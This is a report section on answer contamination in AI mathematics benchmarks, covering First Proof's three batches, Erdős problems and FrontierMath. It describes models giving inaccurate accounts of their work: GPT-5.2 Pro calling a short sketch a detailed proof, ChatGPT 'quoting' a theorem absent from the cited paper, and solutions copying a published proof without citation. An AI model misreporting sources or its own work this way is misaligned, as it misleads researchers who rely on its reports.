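A benchmark can saturate without contamination if every leading model has legitimately learned the task. S can also be high because the task is too hard. If the best model solved 2% of 300 private problems and the fifth best solved 1%, S would be 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. FrontierMath was in roughly this position when it came out, even though its answers had not leaked onto the web and models had plenty of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues recognize this case and call it stagnation, but the index doesn't distinguish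 it from saturation.

So the study doesn't measure whether keeping answers private prevents inflated scores. In its analysis, saturation was most consistently linked to a benchmark's age and number of questions, though the effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old.

### Five routes to an inflated score

Angulo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about private tests by reasoning about how answers get to a model. Their August 2026 taxonomy orders the types of contamination so that the usual remedy for each type fails against the next. The examples in the last column come from benchmarks discussed here and in earlier sections.

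| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question in any form, with its answer | A private test set | Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S |
| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the question | Control over the sources | An arXiv paper behind a RealMath question |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Questions still unresolved at the training cutoff | A forecasting question whose outcome is known |
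| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | New versions with different names or numbers | MuSR mysteries from the same outlines |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolation from the web and review of the transcript | BrowseComp answers on web pages |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination, and only if the test stays isolated, so it doesn't protect against contamination by a sponsor who can read it.

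Secrecy prevents only one of the five types of contamination, direct contamination, but that type includes many of the best-documented leaks. Angulo and colleagues count paraphrases and translations of a question as direct contamination, along with exact copies, so it covers the MATH problems that Qwen2.5 could complete and the GPQA questions in Soofi S. Distributional contamination is also much closer to ordinary practice than the other types. A model that has learned a kind of puzzle well may deserve its score, depending on what the benchmark claims to measure.

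The categories are hard to apply. Two outside coders used them on 41 documents, including developers' reports and papers about evaluation. Their median kappa was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One coder who repeated the work matched their own earlier coding with a kappa of 0.84, so one person could apply the categories consistently even though the two coders applied them differently. The two coders disagreed mostly about when a category was relevant to a document, and less about what the document stated. None of the documents dealt with all five types.

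The acquired type depends on the run, not the benchmark, so Angulo and colleagues want whoever publishes a score to provide the evidence by reporting the controls used in that run. Their form accepts "unknown" as an answer, which is often the only honest one for a closed model's training data.

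## First Proof: public questions with solutions still unpublished

In early February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research questions in a project called First Proof and withheld the proofs for another week. Each question came from one member's research, and that member had solved it in about five pages or less but hadn't yet published the proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe most of the questions as lemmas, or intermediate steps, from larger works whose main results were beyond current AI systems.

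Anyone could read First Proof's questions, whereas FrontierMath's creators keep nearly all of its problems private. The answers are proofs that experts have to check, so a model can't get credit for a lucky guess. Models could search the web, so the only protection against contamination was that, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, nobody had made the answers public online or in a talk. This claim turned out to be wrong for one of the ten questions.

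### What an encrypted solution proves

The group encrypted its proofs on February 5, posted the encrypted files online, and released readable versions on February 13. Anyone who saves an encrypted file and later gets its key can decrypt it and compare the result with the published proof. The group can't change the proof between posting the file and releasing the readable version, because in practice no other key would turn the same file into a different readable proof.

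This shows that a proof existed by February 5 and that its author didn't revise it after seeing the AI attempts. Revising could have been tempting, since Tamara Kolda, who contributed question 10, thought the best AI solution was better than the one in the encrypted file. Encryption also kept web crawlers away from the proofs during the eight days when outsiders were testing models. That protection ended on February 13, and a model with a later training cutoff may have learned all ten proofs.

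Encrypting a solution doesn't show that it is absent from other documents. If the teacher in the school contest had encrypted the argument about remainders and opened the file a week later, the 1987 problem book would still have contained the answer. Encryption also can't show that a coauthor never gave a talk about the result, or that nobody had solved the same problem under another name. On these points, the group relied on its members' knowledge of their own fields. It also excluded any question for which an AI system found an earlier answer that the authors hadn't known about.

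### What was already online

Shortly before the release, the group ran the ten questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think with two prompts, one of which told the model not to search the web. The authors later commented on the best solutions and, for several questions, mentioned earlier related work. Such work can reveal much more of the solution for some questions than for others, as with questions 1, 9 and 10.

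**Question 1**, from Martin Hairer, concerns a probability distribution over random fields that physicists use in quantum field theory. If the same smooth function is added to every field, do the old and new distributions agree on which events have probability zero? The answer is no. Hairer had earlier posted a note on a personal homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's answer simply quoted the note and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

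The note gives the final answer to this question, so it is a paired answer. This is contamination if the model learned the note in training, or retrieval, which the rules allowed, if the model found it during the test. The quotation is consistent with both. The note would have earned full marks on a test that asked only for yes or no, but Hairer didn't accept a reference to a rough sketch as a proof. The models also didn't use the note reliably. In some attempts they started from a false statement and concluded that the answer was yes.

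**Question 9**, from Joe Kileel, asks for polynomial equations that detect whether someone has rescaled a family of four-way tables of numbers according to a simple rule. Kileel and two coauthors had published the three-way version in 2024. The best AI answer, which was essentially correct, came from the prompt that told the model not to use the web. That answer used the same equations as Kileel's proof but a different argument that they work.

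If the model used the 2024 paper, this is ordinary use of the literature. The paper doesn't answer question 9, and several other AI attempts contained the claim that no such equations exist. But Kileel says that a model that found and understood the paper would have "a warm-start". The question was new, but a close variant was public, so question 9 is unseen in the second of the five senses but not in the fifth.

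**Question 10**, from Kolda, is to find a faster way to solve a large system of equations that arises when fitting incomplete data. The best AI solution needed less computation than Kolda's and contained an idea that Kolda hadn't thought of. Kolda then searched for the idea and found it in a 2016 arXiv paper, which makes the solution look less original, though it is still correct. Kolda isn't sure the model got the idea from this paper. If it did, this too is ordinary use of the literature, though without the citation expected of a mathematician. The paper gives a general technique, and the model still had to connect it to this problem.

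These cases differ in how much of the solution the earlier document contained. Hairer's note states the answer to the question, while the other two papers leave the solver to make a connection and prove that it holds. A stricter rule would be hard to defend, because mathematicians also build on earlier papers. The human proof for question 5 closely follows the outline of an earlier paper, as do the best AI attempts.

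Papers on related problems can also mislead a model. On question 3, models often replaced the problem with a related one that the question's author, Lauren Williams, had already solved in a paper with two colleagues.

### The attempts by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Both companies tried the questions with systems that weren't available to the public. OpenAI (2026) posted ten proof attempts on February 14 and judged that at least five of them, for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct. It had at first believed its proof for question 2 too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and outside analysis. Google DeepMind used Aletheia, an AI system for mathematics, and reported that most of the experts it consulted accepted six solutions, for questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The experts disagreed about question 8.

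Questions 5, 9 and 10 are on both lists, and each had closely related work in the published literature. Question 1, the only one with a sketch of its own proof online, is on neither list. A related paper seems to have helped the models more than a leaked answer without a full argument. This fits the authors' comments, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were ten questions and no common grading.

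It's hard to say how much of this work the models did alone. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post on the blog siliconreckoner, quotes OpenAI as saying it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. The post calls this a breach of the rules. The organizers later wrote that they hadn't enforced any rules in the first batch, and they didn't grade the solutions. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some solutions were nearly impossible to check. The first batch is therefore better evidence of how answers leak than of how good the models were.

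### Trial queries as a leak

The group's own testing created another way for questions to reach developers. Over a few weeks, it tried about 20 unpublished candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and later GPT-5.2 Pro, which put them on the companies' servers. Abouzaid and colleagues turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but noted that Google still keeps the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of the terms, OpenAI may keep a chat longer after removing the link to its author, and Google may keep a chat for up to three years if its human reviewers have read it. Even under the 30-day rule, OpenAI could keep a query sent on February 4 until March 6, three weeks after the proofs came out.

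The queries didn't include the human proofs, but a stored chat also contains the model's response. The trials produced essentially correct solutions to questions 9 and 10, so a developer's logs probably contained both questions paired with solutions before the human proofs were public. For those two questions, the exposure probably went beyond the question-only exposure that changed scores very little in the translation experiment.

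The developer would have had no easy way to tell which responses were correct, and nothing suggests that either company trained on them. Still, outsiders have to take it on trust that neither did, as they had to with FrontierMath. OpenAI's attempts came from a model still in training, which could in principle learn from retained queries, whereas a model already on sale normally can't.

### Zero retention and testing before publication

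The second batch, in June 2026, had stricter rules on each of these points. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system outside a zero-data-retention setup, in which the provider doesn't store the query or the response (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The contributors ran their trials in late April through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many companies' models.

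The organizers also meant the trials to catch problems that could be solved easily using existing literature. They dropped two candidates for this reason. In one case, the model immediately reduced the problem to a known result. In the other, a search with a language model found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the author withdrew the problem.

This screening had gaps. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available with zero retention, so the contributors couldn't try the strongest OpenAI model on sale. Anna Gilbert, who contributed a problem, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the models in this setup didn't search the web and often invented references. A model without web access can point only to papers it remembers from training, so the trials were a weak check for recent or obscure papers.

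The organizers then ran four systems on their own servers between May 28 and June 1, before publishing anything. They had experts grade the solutions, and released the problems, human proofs and AI solutions together on June 10. The developers still received the problems during the test, because the systems called the companies' models over the internet. That couldn't affect the scores, since every model had to be public by May 28 and each system had one attempt of up to 24 hours. But it could affect later models, which is one reason First Proof needs new problems each time.

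This order of events removed the need for encryption. The organizers kept the older arrangement for a separate, informal set, releasing two problems on June 17 and promising the solutions a week later. Gilbert's problem went into the public part of the collection. The trial models had struggled with one step in it, but OpenAI had announced so many combinatorics results since then that Gilbert expected models to complete that step.

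### Results of the second batch

Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus; Momus, from Princeton; and one from UCLA. The fourth system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

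The last column gives the closest earlier work that the contributors or referees mentioned.

| Problem | Systems that passed | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT | A technique published by Turetsky |
| 2. Discrete geometry | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT | The contributor's proof of a similar theorem |
| 3. Probability | ProofCouncil | A published argument for special cases |
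| 4. Metric geometry | None | Known tools, used in a somewhat different setting |
| 5. Stochastic equations | ProofCouncil | Papers that stop short of uniqueness |
| 6. Lattices | UCLA, ChatGPT | One paper with a very different argument |
| 7. Topology | All four | Similar objects, but a new definition |
| 8. Matroids | None | A special case of one key step |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT | A recent result by one of the contributors |
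| 10. Von Neumann algebras | None | The same kind of argument for groups |

ProofCouncil passed six problems, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT five each, and Momus one. Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil produced no output on problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. It used the same base model as the two systems that solved that problem, and the organizers thought it would plausibly have solved it too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some solutions fell close to a somewhat murky threshold between passing and failing.

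Problem 2 is the clearest case of a solution built on an earlier paper. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had proved a bound for paper Möbius bands, which are strips joined into a loop with a half twist. A smooth band that doesn't pass through itself must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Problem 2 asks for the same bound when the band consists of flat triangles, each possibly distorted in a prescribed way. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that the published theorem wouldn't apply directly, and that a model would have to find its own proof or translate the old one.

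Three systems translated the old proof from Schwartz's paper. Some of the solutions followed it line by line, down to its unusual terms and the labels T, B, D and H. The ProofCouncil and UCLA solutions never cited the paper, and ChatGPT's cited it only as background for another part of the proof. The organizers say they would have flagged such work for plagiarism if a person had submitted it. The shared labels show that the models had the paper's text, but they may have learned it in training or downloaded it during the test, which allowed limited downloads of papers.

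Nobody had published the proof that problem 2 asks for, so this isn't contamination by a paired answer. The problem still took work, as Momus's failure shows. Momus appealed to Schwartz's theorem as if that settled the matter, and the editors rejected its solution. ProofCouncil also found a construction for the second half of the problem that surprised the referees. But the most difficult idea was already public. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve problem 2 fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might need years. The three passes are evidence that models can adapt a known proof, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could have found that proof themselves.

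Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, writes that the test used problems that "did not appear in the training data". That is probably true of the problem statements and their human proofs, but it is misleading about the most important idea for problem 2. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) more carefully describes First Proof's solutions as known to their contributors but never posted online. That description fits the second batch but is still too strong for Hairer's question.

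Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. The table supports this only in part. Problem 10 transfers a published argument about groups to a harder setting, and no system solved it. Problem 6 had little literature to draw on, yet two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result. So some of the passing solutions seem to have required more than a close match in the literature.

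A model's citation is not reliable evidence of a leak either. On problem 4, ChatGPT "quoted" a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. Someone who saw only the solution might wrongly conclude that the answer had been in print for years.

### After the solutions come out

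Once First Proof publishes a batch, both the problems and their answers are public. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that Ansatz, a newer harness from UCLA, passed all ten problems in the second batch, including the three that every system had failed in June. Nine of its solutions were full and one was partial.

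That result isn't comparable with the scores from June. A language model, rather than human referees, judged the proofs, and the totals include searches that the team continued after a first attempt. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that grading by a model differs from validation by experts. Anyone running a system after June 10 would also need to show that it couldn't reach the published solutions, through the web or a model with a later training cutoff. The official runs didn't need this, because the solutions weren't public yet.

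### The third batch

The third batch followed in October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted unpublished problems with proofs of up to 12 pages, and the organizers chose ten after a first round of refereeing. The organizers had expected the process to resemble the second batch's, but the published outline of the selection doesn't mention trial runs on AI models.

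First Proof (2026) tested five systems between October 2 and 5, again giving them 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. The price of a run had fallen from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model.

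Citations also improved, though only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate ones, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Missing citations make contamination harder to assess, because it is harder to tell a new argument from one the model took from a paper.

These scores are strong evidence that current systems can prove research-level statements whose proofs nobody has published. A model can't have memorized a proof that exists only in its author's files, so this rules out memorization more firmly than a training cutoff, a canary string or a search of the training data could. A closely related proof could still have helped, as problem 2 shows. The problems also cover only a particular kind of research, in which someone had already found the right question and knew that it had a proof of moderate length.

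### Why the batches are hard to compare

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. OpenAI's model went from five to seven. The June report records six passes for ProofCouncil, so a gain of two implies counting problem 6 as a pass, although ProofCouncil had no output on it. By the recorded verdicts, ProofCouncil's gain is three.

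Ten problems are too few to measure such gains. If they were a random sample from a larger pool, a score of seven out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%, and nine out of ten with about 60% to 98%. The standard error of the difference between five and seven out of ten is 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 20-point gain. These two scores alone can't establish the improvement, though it is quite likely real given how much AI mathematics advanced over those months.

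The problems aren't a random sample either. The first batch included two questions that models answered essentially correctly in the organizers' own tests. For the second batch, the organizers looked for problems that a standard approach wouldn't solve, and the trial models solved none of the final ten. Those models would therefore have scored zero because of how the problems were chosen, even if they could solve many unpublished research problems.

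Screening also lowers the scores of newer models. Suppose mathematicians submit 20 problems. An older model solves 8 of them, and a newer one solves the same 8 plus 4 more. The newer model scores 60% on the full set. If the organizers first remove the problems the older model solved, the newer model solves 4 of the remaining 12, or 33%. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro faced a selection like this in June, since the trial models included close relatives of it.

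If the third batch used stronger models for screening, its problems were probably harder for AI, and the rise from five to seven understates the progress. If it did no such screening, some of the rise may come from easier problems. The limit on the human proofs also rose from five pages to eight and then twelve. The third batch introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so a system may score better by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a doubtful proof. Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems blank.

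First Proof could make the batches easier to compare by running one system from the previous batch, unchanged, on each new set of problems before publishing them. For example, GPT-6 Astra's seven would look like a bigger advance if ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved three of the October problems than if ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved six. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's June run cost $117, so the main burden would be the referees' time.

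## Erdős problems: questions with no known solution

First Proof used statements whose proofs existed only in their authors' files. Open problems extend this idea to statements with no known proof. If nobody has ever proved a statement, no training data can contain a proof of it, no matter how recent the data is or how widely people have discussed the question. That reasoning is valid, but nobody can observe that a proof doesn't exist. A benchmark author can establish only that the people who looked for one didn't find it.

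The best-known collection of such questions is erdosproblems.com. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters and offered cash for some of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom started the site in 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) reports that the site had 1,221 problems on October 17, 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were open.

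In a disclaimer on the site's problem pages, Bloom explains that the "open" status reflects the site owner's current belief, and that literature unknown to the owner may already solve the problem. In a forum thread with Stephan, Dillies and colleagues (2026), Bloom added that the status now comes from a wiki that other people can edit. The label therefore means only that some people looked for a solution and failed to find one. Similarly, the organizers of the school contest believed problem 7 was new because none of them knew about the 1987 book.

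### October 2025: ten solutions that already existed

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician, had been using ChatGPT to check the literature. According to *Scientific American*, Sawhney entered one of the open problems and ChatGPT cited a paper that solved it. Sawhney then looked for more with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. Their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems whose published solutions they found, and ten more on which existing papers had made noteworthy partial progress. The site had 685 open problems at the end of that month, so the two had used a chatbot to find published solutions to about 1.4% of the problems listed as open.

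Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced the finds in a post. The Decoder reported that the post made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references. He wrote that the label "open" meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." According to Fortune (2025), the post was later deleted, and OpenAI employees who had spread it apologized.

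Finding the papers was useful. But if a benchmark author had taken the site's open problems that September and argued that no model could have learned their solutions, they would have been wrong about at least ten.

### How people came to check claims

The same mistake soon happened again with a proof that a model had written itself. Early on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Liam Price, posted a GPT-5.2 solution to Problem 333, about sums of sets of integers. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved on its own before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Barreto wrote, "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

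Google DeepMind already knew about the 1977 paper. Between December 2 and 9, its Aletheia agent had attempted all 700 problems then marked open, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The agent's checker kept 212 responses. Mathematicians rejected 137 as fundamentally flawed and set 12 aside as ambiguous. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them relied on a reading of the question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one.

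That left 13 meaningful results, in four groups:

- **New solutions to a whole problem (2).** One of these, for Problem 652, follows immediately from results already in the literature.
- **New solutions to part of a problem (3).**
- **Independent rediscoveries (3).** The agent wrote a correct solution, and people later found another one in the literature.
- **Literature identifications (5).** The agent pointed to an existing solution, as it did for Problem 333.

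Feng and colleagues found that the slowest and hardest step was checking whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended question. At one point they had counted nine new solutions. They found no sign in the agent's reasoning for the three rediscoveries that it had copied the published solutions during the run. The agent could still have learned them in pretraining, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

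Some of the earlier solutions were in unlikely places. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from the 2012 test that China used to select its olympiad team. A 1947 example by the mathematician Marshall Hall disproves the conjecture in Problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. In that case, even the exact date of the question would not indicate the age of the answer.

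These finds also show a selection effect. Suppose 50 of the 700 problems had a published solution that the site's editors didn't know about. The "open" label would then be wrong for 7% of all the problems, but it was wrong for 8 of the 13 (62%) that the agent settled. The agent would have settled 16% of the problems with a published solution and 0.8% of the others. It could look up or remember a published solution, and a problem that someone had solved in passing was probably easy. Even if almost all of a list's "open" labels are correct, they can therefore be wrong for most of the problems a model solves.

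### Terence Tao's record

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It marks whether a solution is full or partial, and sorts results by how much humans contributed and what had already been published. *From Solvers to Research*, a July 2026 survey, describes five categories. The counts below are approximate.

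| Category | Human involvement | Earlier literature | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Not significant | Nobody has identified comparable work | 60 |
| AI alongside literature | Not significant | People identified comparable work afterward | 25 |
| AI building on literature | Not significant | People knew of comparable work beforehand | 40 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant | Varies | 125 |
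| Literature search | Varies | AI helped find prior or related work | 80 |

The first two categories differ only in whether someone has found comparable work. About 25 of their 85 results, or 30%, have such a match, and later discoveries can move more results from the first category to the second. "Comparable" is a looser standard than "identical", so not all 25 were answers a model could have memorized.

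Claims of novelty had become more cautious by January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728. Tao wrote that the result had no match in the existing literature "to the best of our knowledge", though people had found similar results with similar proofs. Tao's wiki also warns against reading much into a problem's age because, as The Decoder summarizes it, a problem open for 50 years may have had nobody working on it.

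### What a computer-checked proof settles

Many of these results come with a proof in Lean, the proof-checking language. The user writes a file with the definitions, the statement to prove, and a placeholder for the proof. The model replaces the placeholder with a chain of small steps, and Lean accepts the file only if each step follows from the ones before it. This removes nearly all doubt that the proof is correct.

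Lean doesn't compare a proof with published mathematics. Harmonic's Aristotle, an AI system for formal proofs, and GPT-5.2 Pro together found the same simple counterexample for Problem 397 that Aletheia had found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists this problem among those that turned out to have earlier solutions. A formal proof would be equally valid whether the model had reasoned its way to the counterexample or learned it from a page about the Chinese test.

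In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported a large search of this kind at Google DeepMind. They ran an agent on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in a public library, and it proved nine. They also had Gemini translate into Lean 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and the agent proved 44.

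The paper describes different checks for the two sets. For the OEIS results, a manual review found that the 44 conjectures were correctly formalized and "previously unproven", though the main text doesn't explain how the reviewers searched for earlier proofs. For the Erdős results, experts on the team checked that each Lean statement matched the original question. The main text mentions no literature search for these nine, but the team logged them on Tao's wiki, where others could look for earlier work.

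A Lean proof establishes only the statement in the file, so it is important to check that the statement matches the question. Problem 125 takes the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the set that do so in base 4, and asks about the "density" of the sums of one number from each. The agent settled the question for one meaning of density, and after the question's wording changed to specify another, it settled that version too. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count the nine statements as belonging to seven problems and consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

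The risk of an overlooked proof is greater for the OEIS results, because few people are likely to have searched for a proof of a minor conjecture about an integer sequence. Gemini chose the conjectures from 2,649 candidates, and its instructions, quoted in *OEIS Open* (2026), were to pick problems that were "not famous open problems". However, in the *OEIS Open* experiments, giving an agent an offline library of mathematics papers didn't raise its accuracy on these conjectures, as it should have if the library had contained many of the proofs. This is weak evidence, because a model could already have learned those papers in training.

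### OpenAI's October release and the disputes over credit

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release contained 722 papers, and the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI reported progress on about 9% of them. It presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% had a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

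Searching for earlier solutions to so many problems takes a huge amount of work. It was the longest step for the DeepMind team, which ended up with only 13 results. Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, which leaves outsiders with little evidence of what the model's input contained.

A proof can omit credit for earlier work even if its result is new. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized a favorite trick in the solutions to two of the October problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. He was stunned by how different the two new uses were, and called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had reused a published technique,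 but Sauer didn't suggest that either problem already had a solution.

The useful test is whether the earlier document settles the question as stated. Erdős's 1977 paper settles Problem 333, so a model could have answered by recall alone. The papers by Sauer, Braun and Alpert don't settle the October problems, so a model that had memorized them would still have had to construct the proofs. A solution that relies on such papers without citing them denies their authors credit, but the omission doesn't show that the answer was in the training data. Problem 652 is borderline because no earlier paper states the answer, but an expert who knew the right results could have derived it at once.

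In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI set out procedures for correcting papers and citations and promised better citations in future releases. It had consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study, and used the group's advice and public recommendations for the release.

A company may also hold part of a solution that a search of the published literature can't find, as with the retained queries in First Proof's first batch. A dispute in September raised this problem after an unreleased OpenAI model proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians and about whether researchers can safely use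 AI companies' tools for unpublished work. These questions don't show that the model learned anything from such work.

### How the fame of a problem changes the inference

An overlooked proof is more likely for an obscure question because fewer mathematicians follow it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has published a proof, and that each mathematician who follows the problem would have a 5% chance of noticing it. If n of them search independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.95ⁿ.

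| People following the problem | Chance that all of them miss an existing proof | Remaining chance that a proof exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The lack of any known proof barely changes the initial 5% chance that a proof of the obscure problem already exists, but it makes an existing proof of the famous one very unlikely. The real difference is probably smaller, because mathematicians in the same field read the same journals and could all miss a remark in another field.

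The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is one of the more famous Erdős problems. It concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many papers had given partial results, and mathematicians generally believed Erdős's conjecture. When an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, the companion paper by nine mathematicians treated the construction as new. Mathematicians would very likely have noticed an earlier published counterexample, because it would have contradicted what most of them believed.

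Feng and colleagues, by contrast, find it "highly plausible" that, years earlier, people had either solved all the remaining minor problems on their agent's list of successes without publishing, or proved more general theorems that covered them. The agent's solutions were so simple that they would attract no attention if a human had found them. The claim about earlier work is a guess, but it fits what happened with Problem 1089. An unpublished solution can't have been in web training data unless someone posted it online, so it bears more on whether the agent was first than on whether the model recalled the answer.

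A problem's fame helps much less in judging whether the ideas in a solution are new. The training data can include the many papers on a famous problem, with their partial results, reductions and failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Following Tao, they describe contamination by earlier literature as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a published solution. Further along, it recombines known results, which can be legitimate research.

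The October release contains an example near the second end. OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Many other theorems depended on such a result, so number theorists couldn't have overlooked an earlier proof. Yet according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The theorem was certainly new, although much of the material for its proof was already in print.

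### Grading without an answer key

If a question has no known solution, a benchmark needs another way to recognize a correct answer. *UQ* (2025) collected unanswered questions from question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to old computers. Language models screened each candidate answer, and experts or the people who had asked the questions then judged those that passed. Answers to 144 questions passed the screening. People checked 91 of these and accepted 10, so the screening was wrong on about nine in ten of the answers they checked.

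*UQ* also posts the models' answers publicly for others to assess. Later training data may therefore include correct and incorrect answers alongside the questions. A question with no reply on a website may still be answered in a textbook, so "unsolved" is a weaker claim here than for an Erdős problem with a long history.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate project from FrontierMath's private problems, uses questions whose answers are much easier to check than to find. A problem might ask for a graph with certain properties, which a program can verify directly. If a problem asks for a construction for every positive integer, the model must supply a general algorithm. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, the program then tests the algorithm on large integers for which nobody knows a construction and a brute-force search would take too long. Passing this test is strong evidence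 that the algorithm works in general, but doesn't prove it.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that a solution counts in the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Models may search the web, which does no harm if the problem is unsolved. The format excludes most open problems, because they ask for a proof rather than an object. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems have no solution of the required form. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs didn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

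According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only company to have bought access to the checking programs. Having a checking program is less serious than having an answer key, since the program doesn't contain a solution. But a developer could use the program to search for a solution and then train its next model on what it found. If that model then succeeded, the result wouldn't show that it had solved an open problem during the test.

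In FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI built with Bloom, models must instead prove or disprove conjectures in Lean. Its 68 conjectures were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them because a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, which also makes an overlooked proof unlikely. The models have no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. With $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and four other models settled none.

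Extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra gave some evidence against recall. The model disproved Problem 74 in all six attempts and proved Problem 126 in all four, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom saw three distinct arguments for each. A model reciting one memorized proof would more likely have produced the same argument each time. The two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same, but that alone doesn't suggest recall, because a problem may have only one accessible solution.

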